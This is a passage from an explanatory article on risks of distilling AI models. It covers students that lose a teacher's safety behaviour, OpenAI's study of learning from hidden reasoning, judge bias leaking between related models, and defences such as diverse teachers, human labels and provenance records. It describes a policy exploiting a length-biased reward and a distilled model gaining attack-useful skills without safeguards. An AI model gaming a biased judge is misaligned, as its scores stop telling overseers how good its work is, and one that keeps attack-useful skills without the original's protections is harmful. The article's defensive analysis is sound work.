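The American models trained on DeepSeek's financial answers did not learn its censorship, plausibly because finance questions rarely call for it. Safety behaviour that a developer wants a student to inherit can be lost for the same reason. A teacher's answers to harmless programming questions, for example, contain many examples of skill and few or no refusals. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, aren't part of the teacher's weights.

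OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a safety risk of unauthorised distillation. From benign work in programming and defensive security, a second model can learn skills that are also useful for attacks, without gaining the protections that limit how people can use the original. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar warning about copied capabilities.

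OpenAI also studied how much a student gains from its teacher's reasoning. It trained copies of one model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and another saw only what a user would see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested, and did worse with less. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to limit what a student learns, but the student still learns a good deal from the visible output. The study was internal, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to protect its models' reasoning.

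The same loss can happen when a company distils its own models. A student that only returns verdicts has little chance to give dangerous help, but one that writes training text or talks to users needs its own safety training and its own safety tests, since the teacher's test results don't carry over to it.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence against a teacher's biases is to use teachers with different origins. Where leakage was strong, much of it depended on the generator and judge being closely related, and in Kim and Choi's experiments hidden traits did not detectably pass between model families. Mixing in data from other sources also reduced leakage roughly in proportion. Extra labels for a small judge cost little, so the main drawback may be lower label quality if the second teacher is worse at judging the task. Teachers from different companies may also share errors,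 because developers often train on one another's outputs.

Human labels can reveal a bias that all the models share. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on comparisons that people had already judged, measuring how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured an answer from a related student than wrongly rejected one:

| Correction | Remaining bias (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Asking the judge to avoid bias | 18.3 |
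| Asking it to reason first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a separate held-out set | 7.3 |

Most of the simple corrections had no effect or made the bias worse. Paraphrasing failed even though removing style had halved leakage in the other experiment, so developers can't assume paraphrasing will work for a given judge. Only measuring the bias on separate examples and adjusting for it reduced the bias by a large amount.

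A human check for one suspected bias can be fairly small. Four hundred pairs of equally good answers would be enough to detect the 60% preference for length in the worked example, because chance alone would rarely produce a figure above 55%. Having one person confirm that each pair is equally good would cost $400 to $4,000 at Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per label. People can also prefer longer answers than they need, so the instructions should have them judge correctness and usefulness separately from length.

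Keeping records of which model produced which data doesn't remove errors, but when someone discovers a fault, a developer can use the records to find which tools share a teacher and which data to replace. The evidence for this defence is indirect. Leakage passed through an intermediate student almost undiminished, so recording only the last model to touch the data isn't enough. Asking a judge whether it recognises a student's work can't replace these records, because the judges in the leakage study usually couldn't tell. Recording the model, version and prompt for every batch takes little effort if the developer does it from the start. Reconstructing the history later may be impossible, especially for public models whose makers don't disclose their training data.

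The last defence is an evaluator unrelated to the training judge, that judge's teacher or the model that wrote the policy's training data, because a link to any of them could inflate the result. It needs to score far fewer answers than the training judge does. Comparing ten checkpoints with the original model on 1,000 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, takes 20,000 judgements, or about $1,000 at five cents each. If the developer repeatedly chooses the checkpoint this evaluator rates highest, the evaluator's biases will start to shape the policy too, so a smaller set of human comparisons should decide the final choice.

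### One teacher can also spread a correction

Despite these risks, a good reason to keep a shared teacher is that its biases are easier to correct. If a developer finds that its teacher overrates long answers, it can correct the teacher's instructions once, collect new labels and retrain every tool that used the old ones. This process is quick for small judges and probes, but not for filters on web text. If the developer had built six tools from six different teachers, it would have to examine each teacher separately and might never find some of their biases.

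But somebody has to notice the error first, which is harder with a shared teacher because all its tools make the same mistake. A developer can get most of both benefits by building its training tools from one teacher and its checks from another source.

Correcting the judge doesn't automatically correct the policies already trained with it. In the worked example, the policy learned to write long answers 90% of the time. A new judge whose scores don't depend on length gives equally good long and short answers the same reward, so further training with it is unlikely to change that share much. The developer would have to return to a version of the policy from before it was trained on the faulty reward, or reward concise answers.
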